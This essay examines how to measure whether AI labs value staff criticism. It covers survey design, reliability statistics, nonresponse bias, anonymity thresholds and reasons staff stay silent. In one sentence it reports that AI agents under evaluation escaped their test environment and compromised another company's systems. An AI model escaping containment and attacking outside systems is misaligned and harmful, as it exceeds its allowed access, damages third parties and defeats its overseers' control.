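# Measuring how much an AI lab's internal culture values criticism

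## What it means for an AI lab to value criticism

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff often see a problem with a model, a safety test or a planned release before outsiders can. Whether this helps depends on whether staff can criticise the company's decisions and what happens to their criticism. A board member, a regulator, a recruit weighing an offer or a member of the public may want to know how a particular lab treats criticism, but most of them have little information beyond what its spokespeople say.

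A lab's assurance that it welcomes criticism may be true, but it is weak evidence, because a spokesperson for a lab that punished its critics would say much the same. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who called the amount of debate inside the company "a good thing", and also reported that OpenAI had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In November 2026 a Google spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report, contracts at Google DeepMind at that time contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade staff to criticise the company even after they left. Google had begun to drop the clause from new contracts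 and said it did not plan to enforce it against former staff.

An executive can sincerely describe a lab as open to criticism and be wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upwards, so the people at the top may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk.

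### Four conditions

A usable definition has to name things that somebody could check. A lab values criticism to the extent that:

1. staff voice criticism of its decisions and practices;
2. the criticism reaches someone who can act on it;
3. it gets a reasoned answer and can change the decision;
4. the critic does not suffer for it, whether through dismissal or through something quieter, such as a worse review or exclusion from projects.

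An AI lab values criticism when staff voice it, people with authority hear and answer it, and critics aren't punished. Losses at each step from voice to answer multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff voice seven in ten of their serious concerns, that seven in ten of those reach someone with authority, and that seven in ten of those get a reasoned answer. Only about a third of the concerns (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) then get an answer, even though most survive each step. Punishing a critic also discourages later criticism, because colleagues who see it happen this year are less likely to speak up next year.

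### Neighbouring terms

Psychological safety is the best known of several established terms in management and safety research that overlap with this definition. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined it as a shared belief among a team's members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, and built a questionnaire to measure it. Among 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, she found that those with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which was in turn associated with better performance. Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, distinguishes psychological safety from permissiveness and from group cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological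 safety* summarises a later article in which Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey add that leaders should consider everyone's input but need not agree with it. A team can therefore be psychologically safe even if nothing its members say reaches the people who decide on a release.

The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or spend time and effort trying to influence it (voice), which Hirschman considered more demanding in normal times. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, use "organizational silence" for workplaces where voice is absent because employees who know the truth about a problem do not dare tell their superiors, having come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. Futility deserves as much attention as fear, because even a perfect guarantee against retaliation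 would not address it. NYU Stern's *Research in the News* describes interviews with 40 employees of knowledge companies, most of whom had concerns they had not raised with their supervisors. The third most common reason was the belief that raising them would make no difference.

Campos and colleagues define a speak-up culture as a workplace where employees feel comfortable raising concerns without fear of the consequences. They treat it as nearly the same as aviation's "just culture", in which people can report problems without retaliation. In aviation, though, this protection normally covers honest mistakes but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. Both terms mainly describe how safe it is to report a problem, rather than what managers do with the report.

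Safety culture is broader than valuing criticism. SKYbrary's *Safety Culture*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, defines it as "the way safety is perceived, valued and prioritised in an organisation", which includes habits and values unrelated to criticism. Questionnaires record safety climate, which is what staff perceive at one moment. Morrison and Milliken similarly use "climate of silence" for the shared perception that speaking up is dangerous and futile. The difference between culture and climate matters because perceptions may shift within weeks of a reassuring speech while habits stay the same. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that safety cultures grow out of an organisation's social dynamics and that adopting their elements does not reduce risk predictably.

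### Four hard cases

A lab whose staff argue constantly but whose executives never change a decision may well be psychologically safe, and the executives may even have been right every time. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think this pattern is dangerous. They examine the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and conclude that in all three, people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled through proper processes. *Challenger* fits this description best. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against it because the O-ring seals might fail in freezing weather. The right people heard them, but schedule pressure had by then put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to wait. Three Mile Island fits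 less well because, by the paper's own account, the crucial information never reached anyone able to act on it. Since all three cases ended in disaster, they cannot show how often an overruled objection turns out to be correct.

Barkett and colleagues' remedy does help with the hard case. They want labs to document each safety objection, answer it in writing and escalate it outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship. A written answer shows whether the decision-maker engaged with the objection or just used their rank to overrule it. A run of rejections is tolerable if the answers are good, but when hundreds of objections of varying quality have changed nothing, it becomes hard to believe that any could.

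Even when a lab changes a decision that staff criticised, the criticism may not be the reason. Curi reports that OpenAI staff say they helped turn the company from resisting AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and that its president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. A company spokesperson said its policy positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Both accounts may be partly true, and an outsider cannot tell how much each influence mattered.

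A lab with no complaints is also hard to assess, because its staff may be content or may be withholding criticism. Morrison and Milliken observe that top managers may read silence as consensus and success, and SKYbrary lists under-reporting from fear of recrimination among the hazards that are hard to see in an organisation with few incidents. Staff may stay silent even if nobody has been punished. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may wrongly connect the two events and spread the story, and the belief that the critic was punished then keeps people quiet. An assessor therefore cannot interpret a count of zero complaints until someone asks staff, in a way they trust, what they have held back.

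Other labs might welcome criticism of a test or a training method but resent criticism of the company's strategy. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiles Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who worked on electricity grids and objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel. (Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.) A form for reporting faults in models isn't designed for that kind of objection. The largest questions are also about strategy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that people inside both companies are debating whether to release future models publicly and whether to train new ones at all. It makes sense to judge the four conditions separately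 for each subject of criticism, since a lab could meet them all for technical matters and none for strategy, and a single score would hide the difference. To meet the conditions for strategy, executives have to answer criticism of it, but they don't have to put it to a vote.

Morrison and Milliken advise leaders to reward employees who come forward with risky information, which is reasonable where people are afraid to speak up. But if promotion follows visible dissent, ambitious staff will supply it, and managers will face many objections of little value. Sincerity is a poor test of an objection, because a colleague whose job is to attack a plan can find real faults without believing the plan is bad. *Unsafe at any AUC* advises giving people responsibility for questioning safety claims, finding unsupported assumptions and tracing plausible routes to failure, rather than simply adding a negative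 voice. This suggests a better test, which is whether an objection names an assumption or a route to failure that the decision-maker can check. Performed dissent tends not to, so people can voice it, be heard and go unpunished for years without affecting a decision.

### Why labs are hard to measure

All of this could apply to a hospital or a bank. Several features of AI labs make measurement harder there.

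Much of the evidence is confidential. OpenAI fired three safety staff who were involved in investigating a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter answering the allegations against them, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. An outsider who reads both sides cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified or a pretext without seeing the confidential material.

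Lab employees have financial reasons not to leave and not to criticise their employer publicly. They receive much of their pay as equity that vests over time, so they forfeit the unvested part if they leave early. Equity was also at the centre of the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) divided the gross value of Anthropic's outstanding staff options and stock units at its flotation price by about 5,300 employees and got about $43.9 million each. Holdings vary widely, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, expected at least 400 early hires to hold $100 million or more. Neither figure separates vested from unvested stock, but even employees who own shares outright lose money if public criticism lowers the price. Hirschman generally treated exit as costless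 apart from loyalty, which is far from true here. Anthropic's leaders seem aware of the problem. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) says the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if a decision made for safety reasons sent its stock to zero.

There are also few comparable employers, so a reputation as a troublemaker may follow a researcher to all of them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed career prospects in 43–57% of its cases. Those cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries, so they probably overrepresent dramatic ones. The most sought-after scientists are in a stronger position because they are scarce themselves. Curi describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable vesting schedules and enormous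 leverage over employers. A company-wide average would hide the difference between employees who can speak freely and those who cannot.

Labs make release decisions quickly. A reasoned reply to criticism that arrives a week after launch comes too late to affect the release, and a yearly survey will hardly show whether replies came in time.

Finally, staff disagree about the size of the risks. Some of the insiders Mills cites believe the problem of controlling advanced models is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Several employees told her that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. That is both a complaint about listening and a judgement about AI. Two colleagues who received the same careful answer from the same executive could rate it differently depending on how dangerous they think the models are. Any survey of lab staff will therefore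 partly measure their views on AI risk as well as how well executives listen.

### Reasons for limits on dissent

More criticism is not always better, because making and answering it takes time, and at a lab both tasks often fall to the same few experts. Criticism can also make a company erratic. Curi reports that policymakers in Washington find AI companies inconsistent on regulation, and that one source close to the administration thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Secrecy also has legitimate uses, since details of a security flaw or a dangerous capability can do harm in the wrong hands. A lab that let every employee circulate them in the name of openness would be reckless.

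Criticism can also be wrong. When some staff want training to stop and others think the risks are manageable, no decision will satisfy both, and a measure that rewarded executives for giving way would also reward them for doing so when the critics were mistaken. The definition therefore requires a reasoned answer and a real possibility of change, but doesn't require that a fixed share of decisions be reversed. A lab may restrict who sees the evidence, provided that a critic can still take it to someone with both clearance and authority, either inside the lab or at a regulator.

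### What each method can observe

No method measures all four conditions equally well. Ratings by outside organisations, for instance, rely heavily on published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one lab 25% for speak-up culture because the lab's safety framework (its published policy for limiting severe risks) mentioned a policy on raising concerns but did not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The score is a fair assessment of what the lab promised, but it doesn't show how the lab has treated anyone who has raised a concern.

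| Method | Voiced | Heard | Answered | Unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Yes, including concerns that staff held back | As staff perceive it | As staff perceive it | Fear and reported retaliation, among current staff who reply |
| Internal records of objections | Only those that entered a formal channel | Yes | Yes, if the lab logs replies and outcomes | Only with pay, promotion and departure data |
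| Independent audits | Yes, through interviews | Yes | Yes, for the decisions the auditors examine | Partly, through interviews and personnel files |
| Outside ratings | No, only whether channels exist | No, only the formal route | No, only a promise to answer | No, only a promise of protection |
| Resignations, dismissals and leaks | Some of it, often late | Occasionally | Occasionally, usually from one side | Severe cases, often with the cause in dispute |

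## Staff surveys and how answers become a company score

A survey asks every employee the same questions, so it includes people who don't appear in complaint records. Outsiders usually see the result as one percentage. Producing it requires someone to choose the wording, decide how to treat "don't know" answers, average over teams, and make an assumption about everyone who didn't reply. Some of these choices can shift the figure by ten points or more without any change in how the company treats its critics.

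### Four established questionnaires

Researchers who study psychological safety mostly use the scale that Edmondson published in 1999. Psych Safety's *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* cites a preprint review by Liu and colleagues that found it was used in 130 of 238 samples. Respondents rate seven statements about their own team, covering whether teammates hold mistakes against people, members can bring up tough issues, the team rejects people for being different, it is safe to take a risk, it is hard to ask for help, anyone would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, and the team values the respondent's skills. Edmondson mixed positive and negative wording so that people who agree with everything would not inflate the score. None of the statements concerns anyone outside the team, so a high score doesn't show that executives read the team's reports.

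Liang, Farh and Farh's scale measures two ways of speaking up, with five statements for each. Promotive voice is suggesting improvements, and prohibitive voice is warning about practices that may do harm. *Psychometric Validation of the Dutch Version of the Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (Sijbom and Koen, 2021) prints all ten statements. The prohibitive ones include speaking up honestly about problems that could cause serious loss, even when others disagree, and pointing out problems even if that harms relations with colleagues. Among 121 employees of Dutch consultancies, the average was 3.85 out of 5 for promotive voice and 3.45 for prohibitive voice, and the two correlated at only 0.48. Staff at a lab may therefore make many suggestions but give few warnings, and a combined voice score would hide that difference.

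A high voice score on the scale doesn't rule out a serious concern that nobody has mentioned. Sijbom and Koen point to research showing that voice and silence are separate behaviours rather than opposites, so someone can speak up about ten things and keep quiet about an eleventh. Supervisors' ratings are also limited to what they heard about. In *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (2012), the study behind the scale, supervisors reported on the voice of 239 employees.

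Hospitals have the largest programme of such surveys. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs the Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS). AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* explains the intended meaning of each item. Four items make up a measure called Communication Openness: how often staff speak up when something may harm a patient, how often they do so when the person at fault has more authority, how often those with authority are open to their concerns, and how often staff are afraid to ask questions. "Open" here means willing to listen and consider, so a manager who never replied could still get the top score. Other items cover action, such as whether supervisors deal with concerns staff raise and whether staff hear about changes made after reports. The developers dropped a more direct item on whether changes follow an error, according to the *Listing of pilot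 survey items dropped from the final HSOPS 2.0*. Most of the survey is about the respondent's own unit, because that is what hospital staff know best. At an AI lab, the people who decide on a release are usually well above the unit level.

The questionnaire closest to a lab's needs comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which surveyed its own employees. Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey for High-Performing Aviation*. They collected more than 700 items from 13 existing instruments and kept about 300 that fitted the ten traits of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety culture model. Psychologists and human-factors specialists outside the team then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each item measured what it was meant to. The team dropped items averaging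 below 70, which left 146. FAA representatives then rated, from 0 to 10, whether colleagues in their own work groups could understand and answer each item. The team dropped items averaging below 7 and made some last cuts, which left a survey of 75 items.

Several of those 75 items directly concern criticism. Staff rate whether it is acceptable to challenge the way things are done, whether leaders seek and respect differing opinions, and whether people get timely feedback on how the organisation is handling their concerns. In another item, they rate whether leaders explain decisions that go against professional recommendations, which is very close to what happens when an executive overrules a safety evaluator's advice.

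To keep the survey short, the FAA gave each person two randomly chosen items per trait, and the median respondent finished in 7.6 minutes. Because nobody answered all 75 items, Worthington and colleagues could not test statistically whether the items really group into ten traits. The questionnaire so far rests on expert judgement, and they recommend giving everyone the full set next time.

| Questionnaire | Voiced | Heard | Answered | Unpunished |
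|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmondson's scale | Whether members can raise tough issues | Only by teammates | Not covered | Yes, but only by teammates |
| Liang, Farh and Farh's voice scale | Yes | One item on telling management | Not covered | Not covered |
| AHRQ's hospital survey | Yes | Yes, mostly within the unit | Whether supervisors act and staff hear of changes | Fear of asking questions, blame for errors |
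| FAA survey by Worthington and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Feedback, and reasons for overruling specialists | Yes |

None of the four counts concerns that people kept to themselves, shows whether a criticism changed a particular decision, or separates criticism of technical work from criticism of strategy.

### Draft items for an AI lab

A lab could fill these gaps with a short set of questions, most of them about events rather than feelings:

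1. In the past six months, did you have a serious concern about a model, a test, a release or the company's strategy? (Technical, strategic, both, neither)
2. Whom did you tell about the most serious one? (A manager, a formal channel, only close colleagues, nobody)
3. If you told nobody who could act on it, why not? (I feared the consequences, I thought nothing would change, I didn't know whom to tell, someone else had raised it)
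4. Did it reach a person with the authority to change the decision? (Yes, no, don't know)
5. Did you get an answer that dealt with your reasons? (Before the decision took effect, afterwards, never)
6. Did the decision change, at least partly, because of what you or others raised? (Yes, no, don't know)
7. In the past year, have you seen a colleague's review, assignments or standing suffer after they criticised a decision? (Yes, no)
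8. I could criticise the company's strategy as openly as a technical choice without harming my prospects here. (Five points, from strongly disagree to strongly agree)

Questions 1 to 3 cover whether staff voice criticism, question 4 whether it is heard, questions 5 and 6 whether it gets an answer and can change anything, and questions 7 and 8 whether the critic suffers for it. Only people who raised a concern answer questions 4 to 6, so the lab has to publish how many people that is. It should also publish the result for every step. If seven in ten concerns get through each step, the lab could truthfully announce that 70% of staff with a serious concern had raised it, even though only about a third of all staff with a serious concern had received a reasoned answer.

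If one well-known researcher loses her job after a public dispute, several hundred colleagues may answer yes to question 7. The result would then reflect how far the news spread rather than how often the company punishes critics. The answers can show that staff believe there has been retaliation, but counting cases requires personnel records.

Nobody has tested these eight questions, and wording that looks clear to its author is often unclear to respondents. *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, by Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues, describes 56 interviews in which staff completed draft questions for the hospital survey and then explained how they had understood them. AHRQ advises American hospitals to leave the word "culture" out of the survey's title because some respondents take it to mean ethnicity and race. "Safety" would cause similar trouble at an AI lab, where one engineer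 may think of chatbots that refuse harmful requests, another of network security and a third of human extinction. The eight questions therefore refer to models, tests, releases and strategy instead.

### From answers to a percentage

Hospitals usually score a survey item by the percentage of people who choose one of the two favourable answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with negatively worded items reversed. A measure made of several items gets the average of their percentages. In the hospital pilot, the four Communication Openness items scored 83%, 71%, 73% and 71%, which averages 74.5%. A lab should care most about the item on speaking up when someone with more authority is doing something unsafe, which scored 71%, compared with 83% for speaking up in general.

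The mean of the raw answers can hide differences that the percentage of positive answers shows. If all ten members of a team choose 4 out of 5, the mean is 4.0 and 100% are positive. If seven choose 5, two choose 2 and one chooses 1, the mean is still 4.0, but only 70% are positive and the other three are negative. However, percentages count mild and strong agreement alike. It is best to publish the whole distribution, which adds one line per item.

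The hospital and FAA methods both leave out "don't know" answers before computing the score, which can make agreement look more widespread than it is. On the hospital item about challenging someone with more authority, 22% of respondents chose "does not apply or don't know" and 7% gave no answer. The item's 71% positive score counts only the remaining respondents, so about half of everyone surveyed answered positively. The effect will be larger at a lab for items about what happens to criticism after it leaves the team. Suppose 40 of 100 people agree that staff criticism changes decisions, 10 disagree and 50 don't know. The lab can report 80% agreement, although half its staff don't know whether criticism changes decisions.

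In the FAA's survey, too, some items about how the organisation investigates and resolves problems drew more than 20% neutral answers or more than 10% "don't know". Worthington and colleagues suggest that the items may not have applied to the people who gave these answers, or that those people may have been reluctant to answer truthfully. They propose following up with interviews or group discussions.

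### Reliability and agreement

Analysts usually report a few statistics alongside the survey results. Each measures something narrower than the overall quality its name seems to guarantee.

Cronbach's alpha shows how closely the items in a scale move together:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (Σsᵢ² / s_T²)]

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i (how widely people's answers spread around the average), Σ means adding these variances over all the items, and s_T² is the variance of people's total scores. Alpha is zero if answers to different items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. It rises towards 1 if people who score high on one item also score high on the others, because total scores then spread out more. By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable.

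When items have equal variances, the formula shortens to α = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r], where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Edmondson printed all 21 correlations between her seven items, and they average about 0.40. With k = 7 and r = 0.40, the formula gives 0.82, the alpha she reported. With 14 items and the same average correlation, it would give 0.90. So a questionnaire can gain reliability just by being longer, and it gains even more if the added items reword earlier ones.

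Sijbom and Koen found an internal consistency of 0.86 for the promotive half of the voice scale and 0.74 for the prohibitive half, and Communication Openness reached 0.83 in the hospital pilot. A measure of all four conditions together should not aim for such values, because a lab might protect its critics but ignore them. Items about punishment should then score differently from items about whether critics get answers. In a similar case, Sorra and colleagues sensibly kept their staffing items, which reached only 0.67, because the content mattered.

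Alpha concerns items. Whether people in a team agree with one another is a separate matter, and a common measure of it is

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²_E

where s² is the variance of the team's answers to an item and σ²_E is the variance to expect if people picked their answers at random, each option being equally likely. For a scale with A options, σ²_E = (A² − 1) / 12, which is 2 for five options. A team whose answers have a variance of 0.5 gets 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which indicates fairly strong agreement. If half of a large team choose "agree" (4) and half choose "disagree" (2), the variance is 1 and r_wg is 0.5. The team's average is then 3, an answer that nobody gave.

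A high r_wg shows that employees gave similar answers, whether those answers were favorable or not. A team in which everyone is certain that critics get punished would also score close to 1. The comparison with random answering can also overstate consensus, because employees who habitually tick "agree" will appear to share a view of the company when they may not.

The last of these statistics, ICC(1), an intraclass correlation, shows whether teams differ:

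ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1) × MSW]

MSB is the mean square between teams, which measures how far team averages lie from the overall average. MSW is the mean square within teams, which measures how far individuals lie from their own team's average. The number of people per team is m. A value near 0 means that knowing someone's team does not help predict their answer. A value of 1 would mean that teammates all give the same answer and answers differ only between teams.

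Edmondson found that MSB was 6.98 times MSW for psychological safety. With nine people per team, the formula gives (6.98 − 1) / (6.98 + 8) ≈ 0.40, close to the 0.39 she reported. For internal motivation, which she expected to vary from person to person rather than from team to team, the value was 0.03. Working conditions within the same company evidently differed greatly between teams.

Hospitals as a whole seem to differ much less. The pilot study gives Communication Openness a "site-level reliability" of 0.78, but that figure describes the average of all of a hospital's respondents and rises with their number. The standard formula is m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC], where m is the number of respondents per hospital. With the pilot's average of 174, an ICC of only about 0.02 gives 0.78. If this rough calculation is right, the hospital where somebody worked explained about 2% of the variation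 in individual answers. The studies covered factory teams and hospitals, not AI labs, and their questions differed, but the contrast suggests that a researcher choosing between two labs may learn more from the particular teams' scores than from the company averages.

### The people who did not answer

Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees, that 600 answer its survey, and that 80% of those (480 people) agree that they can raise concerns without fear. The lab will probably publish 80%, perhaps with a margin of error. The formula for a 95% margin is

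1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] × √[(N − n) / (N − 1)]

where p is the share who agree (0.8), n is the number who answered (600) and N is the size of the workforce (1,000). The first part gives 3.2 percentage points. The last part shrinks that because the survey reached more than half of the company, and the result is about 2 points. So the lab could report 80%, plus or minus 2.

That margin is valid only if the 600 are a random draw from the 1,000. They aren't, since each of them decided to reply, and people who skip a survey may differ from those who answer it (nonresponse bias). Without any assumption about the other 400, the true share could be anywhere from 48% (480 out of 1,000), if none of them would have agreed, to 88% (880 out of 1,000), if all of them would have. In general, the lower bound is the response rate times p, and the upper bound adds the share who did not respond. Here the gap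 between the bounds is 40 points, ten times as wide as the range implied by the margin of error.

Real surveys often have lower response rates. The FAA invited 7,734 employees and got usable answers from 2,879, a response rate of 37.2%, which leaves the bounds almost 63 points apart. The final hospital pilot got 38%. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, a guide for hospitals in New South Wales, recommends a minimum of 30%, at which the bounds are 70 points apart. Higher rates are possible. Edmondson heard from 90% of the members of the 51 teams that took part, and Worthington and colleagues note that US Department of Energy surveys have sometimes come close to the atomic energy agency's 70% target.

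The extremes are unlikely, because some of the 400 were on holiday or busy with a release. But even the direction of the error is hard to guess. Angry employees may be keen to reply, which would make the lab look worse than it is. Those who have given up on being heard have little reason to reply, and their absence would make it look better. Even among FAA staff who took part in their survey, the average rating for the statement that managers would make meaningful improvements based on the results was 2.67 out of 5.

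A common check is to compare respondents with the workforce on known characteristics such as department and seniority. This helps when departments differ, but it cannot detect whether the disillusioned members of every department did not respond. It also depends on respondents being labelled correctly. One FAA office accounted for 5.8% of the answers but only 1.0% of the workforce, which, taken literally, means that more people answered from that office than worked there. Some respondents probably picked the wrong office from the list, and the team did not check answers against employment records because it wanted to protect confidentiality.

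SKYbrary suggests running two independent surveys in parallel when a survey's validity is in doubt, and says that this has produced comparable results. Agreement would show that the result doesn't depend on who ran the survey. But if the same people ignore both surveys, the results will agree and share the same error.

It would be better to spend the money on following up with a random sample of those who did not reply. If the lab's outside contractor picks 100 of the 400 at random, gets answers from all of them, and finds that 60 agree, the estimate for the whole company is (480 + 0.6 × 400) / 1,000 = 72%, with a margin of about 3 points. That is lower than 80%, but far more informative than a range from 48% to 88%. It is hard, however, to get all 100 to answer, and to answer truthfully just after being singled out.

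### Small groups inside a good average

Even if everyone answers, a company-wide score can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 82% of 950 ordinary employees agree that they can raise concerns without fear, but only 40% of the 50 safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour before release, agree. The company's score is (779 + 20) / 1,000 = 79.9%. If the evaluators had felt as safe as everyone else, it would have been 82%. Most readers would dismiss this two-point difference as noise, even though 60% of the evaluators, whose criticism matters most to the public, did not agree that they could raise concerns without fear.

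A lab could fix this by publishing the evaluators' score separately, but results for small groups can threaten anonymity. A manager who sees that one person in a team of four feels unsafe can guess who it is. The FAA therefore received results only for groups of at least eight respondents. The Clinical Excellence Commission sets the same minimum and tells teams of fewer than eight to hold a facilitated discussion instead. Because the minimum applies to respondents, not members, a team needs about 14 people to get its own result at a 60% response rate, and about 22 at the FAA's rate. If fifty evaluators were split into teams of six or seven, no team would get its own result even if everyone replied.

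A threshold of eight respondents can also fail to protect people. If a company reports that none of the eight respondents in a team feel safe, everybody knows how each of them answered. Readers can sometimes work out a withheld score by subtraction. Suppose a department's 30 respondents are 80% positive (24 people) and the 24 respondents in its larger team are 87.5% positive (21 people). Even if the company withholds the smaller team's score, anyone can calculate that three of its six respondents are not positive. Whoever publishes the results has to look for such combinations and withhold further figures, which leaves even less information public.

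Pooling answers is the most practical compromise. The 50 evaluators can form one group across their seven teams, and a contractor who holds the raw answers can report on that group without showing the company results for any smaller one. Pooling several surveys also works where the same few people do a job for years, though it makes changes harder to see. Some noise remains, since one person in a group of eight accounts for 12.5 points.

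The lab or its contractor should name the groups before the survey. Otherwise managers can pick the divisions that look best, and critics can pick the worst. If twenty groups of 30 respondents all had a true rate of 80%, chance alone would put the lowest at around 65%, which critics could report as a real difference. Managers should be one of the named groups because, in the research that Worthington and colleagues review, leaders see their organisation's safety culture more favourably than other staff do. A lab with many managers will get a higher average for that reason alone.

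### Comparing labs and years

Recruits and regulators will want to compare labs' scores, and the clearest evidence of how fragile such comparisons are comes from the hospital questionnaire. In a 2017 pilot across 44 hospitals, its developers randomly assigned staff within each unit to the old or the new version. The two groups worked in the same places under the same managers, yet scores on the new version averaged 17 percentage points higher. The developers judged this too large a break for hospitals tracking their own results over time, so they moved some wording back towards the original. In the next pilot, most items still came out higher on the new version, by about seven points on average.

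If two labs write their own questions, a ten-point difference between their scores means very little. AHRQ's hospital survey database accepts results only from hospitals that used the core items without changing the text or answer options (*Participating in the SOPS® Hospital Survey Database*). Labs that wanted comparable figures would need a similar rule, and would also need to run their surveys over the same period and treat "don't know" answers the same way.

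A shared benchmark also depends on who joins. According to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, the 2024 report covers 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 staff. But participation is voluntary, and AHRQ puts the number of US hospitals at about 6,193 and says it cannot estimate how precisely the database reflects them. With only a handful of AI labs to compare, one lab's refusal to take part would remove a large part of the field. Results also vary by subject. According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, 80% of respondents in the 2024 data gave favourable answers about their supervisors' support for safety, against 64% about fair treatment of staff who make mistakes. A lab that announced 75% would look good or bad depending on which of the two it had asked about.

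Staff at different labs may judge the same survey question by different standards. If one lab's staff worry more about AI than another's, the same treatment may earn the two labs different scores. Psychologists say a survey has measurement invariance when people with the same experience give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Sijbom and Koen tested the Dutch voice scale for this. They found invariance over three months among the same employees, but only partial invariance between men and women, which means that some items worked differently for the two groups. A survey would need the same kind of test across labs before its scores could be used to rank them.

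Surveyors can also correct for differing standards by asking everyone to rate the same invented case. Suppose the case is an engineer who reports a flaw in a safety test and gets a two-line reply the day after launch. If staff at one lab rate its handling 4 out of 5 and staff at another rate it 2, the first group is more lenient. If both groups then give their own employers a 4, the second lab probably treats its critics better.

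Comparing a lab with its own past avoids some of these problems but adds another, because labs hire fast. Suppose 60% of a lab's 500 employees say that they can raise concerns without fear. Over the next year the lab hires another 500 people, who are enthusiastic and have not yet had to object to anything, and 90% of them agree. The score rises to 75%, although none of the original employees has changed their mind. Departures can also raise the score. If nobody had joined and 100 of the 200 original employees who did not agree had resigned, 300 of the remaining 400 would agree, which is again 75%.

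The FAA invited only people who had worked there for at least a year to take its survey. This keeps out first impressions, but at a lab that has just doubled in size it would exclude half of the workforce, including people from competitors who can make comparisons their colleagues can't. It is better to report results by length of service, and better still to follow the same individuals from one survey to the next and include the last answers of those who left. This requires someone to link each person's answers over time, and employees will agree to that only if they trust whoever can match names to answers.

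## Getting truthful answers from staff who fear consequences

Staff at a lab that punishes its critics have good reason to hide the punishment from a survey, so the worst cultures may score better than middling ones. Suppose that 10% of staff at one lab fear retaliation and 90% of them admit it, while at another lab 40% fear it and only 20% of them admit it. A survey would find fear among 9% of staff at the first lab and 8% at the second. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, suspect that harassment complaints mislead in the same way and may be lowest where harassment is worst. A high response rate doesn't correct this error, because it comes from staff who respond but hide their fear.

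### Why staff hold back

Fear of being identified is the most obvious reason staff might not answer truthfully, and lab employees have grounds for it. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, OpenAI once tried to trace a leak by building a custom version of ChatGPT to compare published reporting with internal Slack messages, email and documents. An employee who knows this may doubt that a written survey comment is anonymous, since the lab could match its phrasing to their messages, whereas a ticked box reveals much less about who ticked it.

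Money and loyalty can also keep people quiet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after media coverage. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so those it dismisses could lose large future payouts. Anonymity protects respondents from dismissal, but employees who hold stock or like their colleagues may still not want a bad score to come out.

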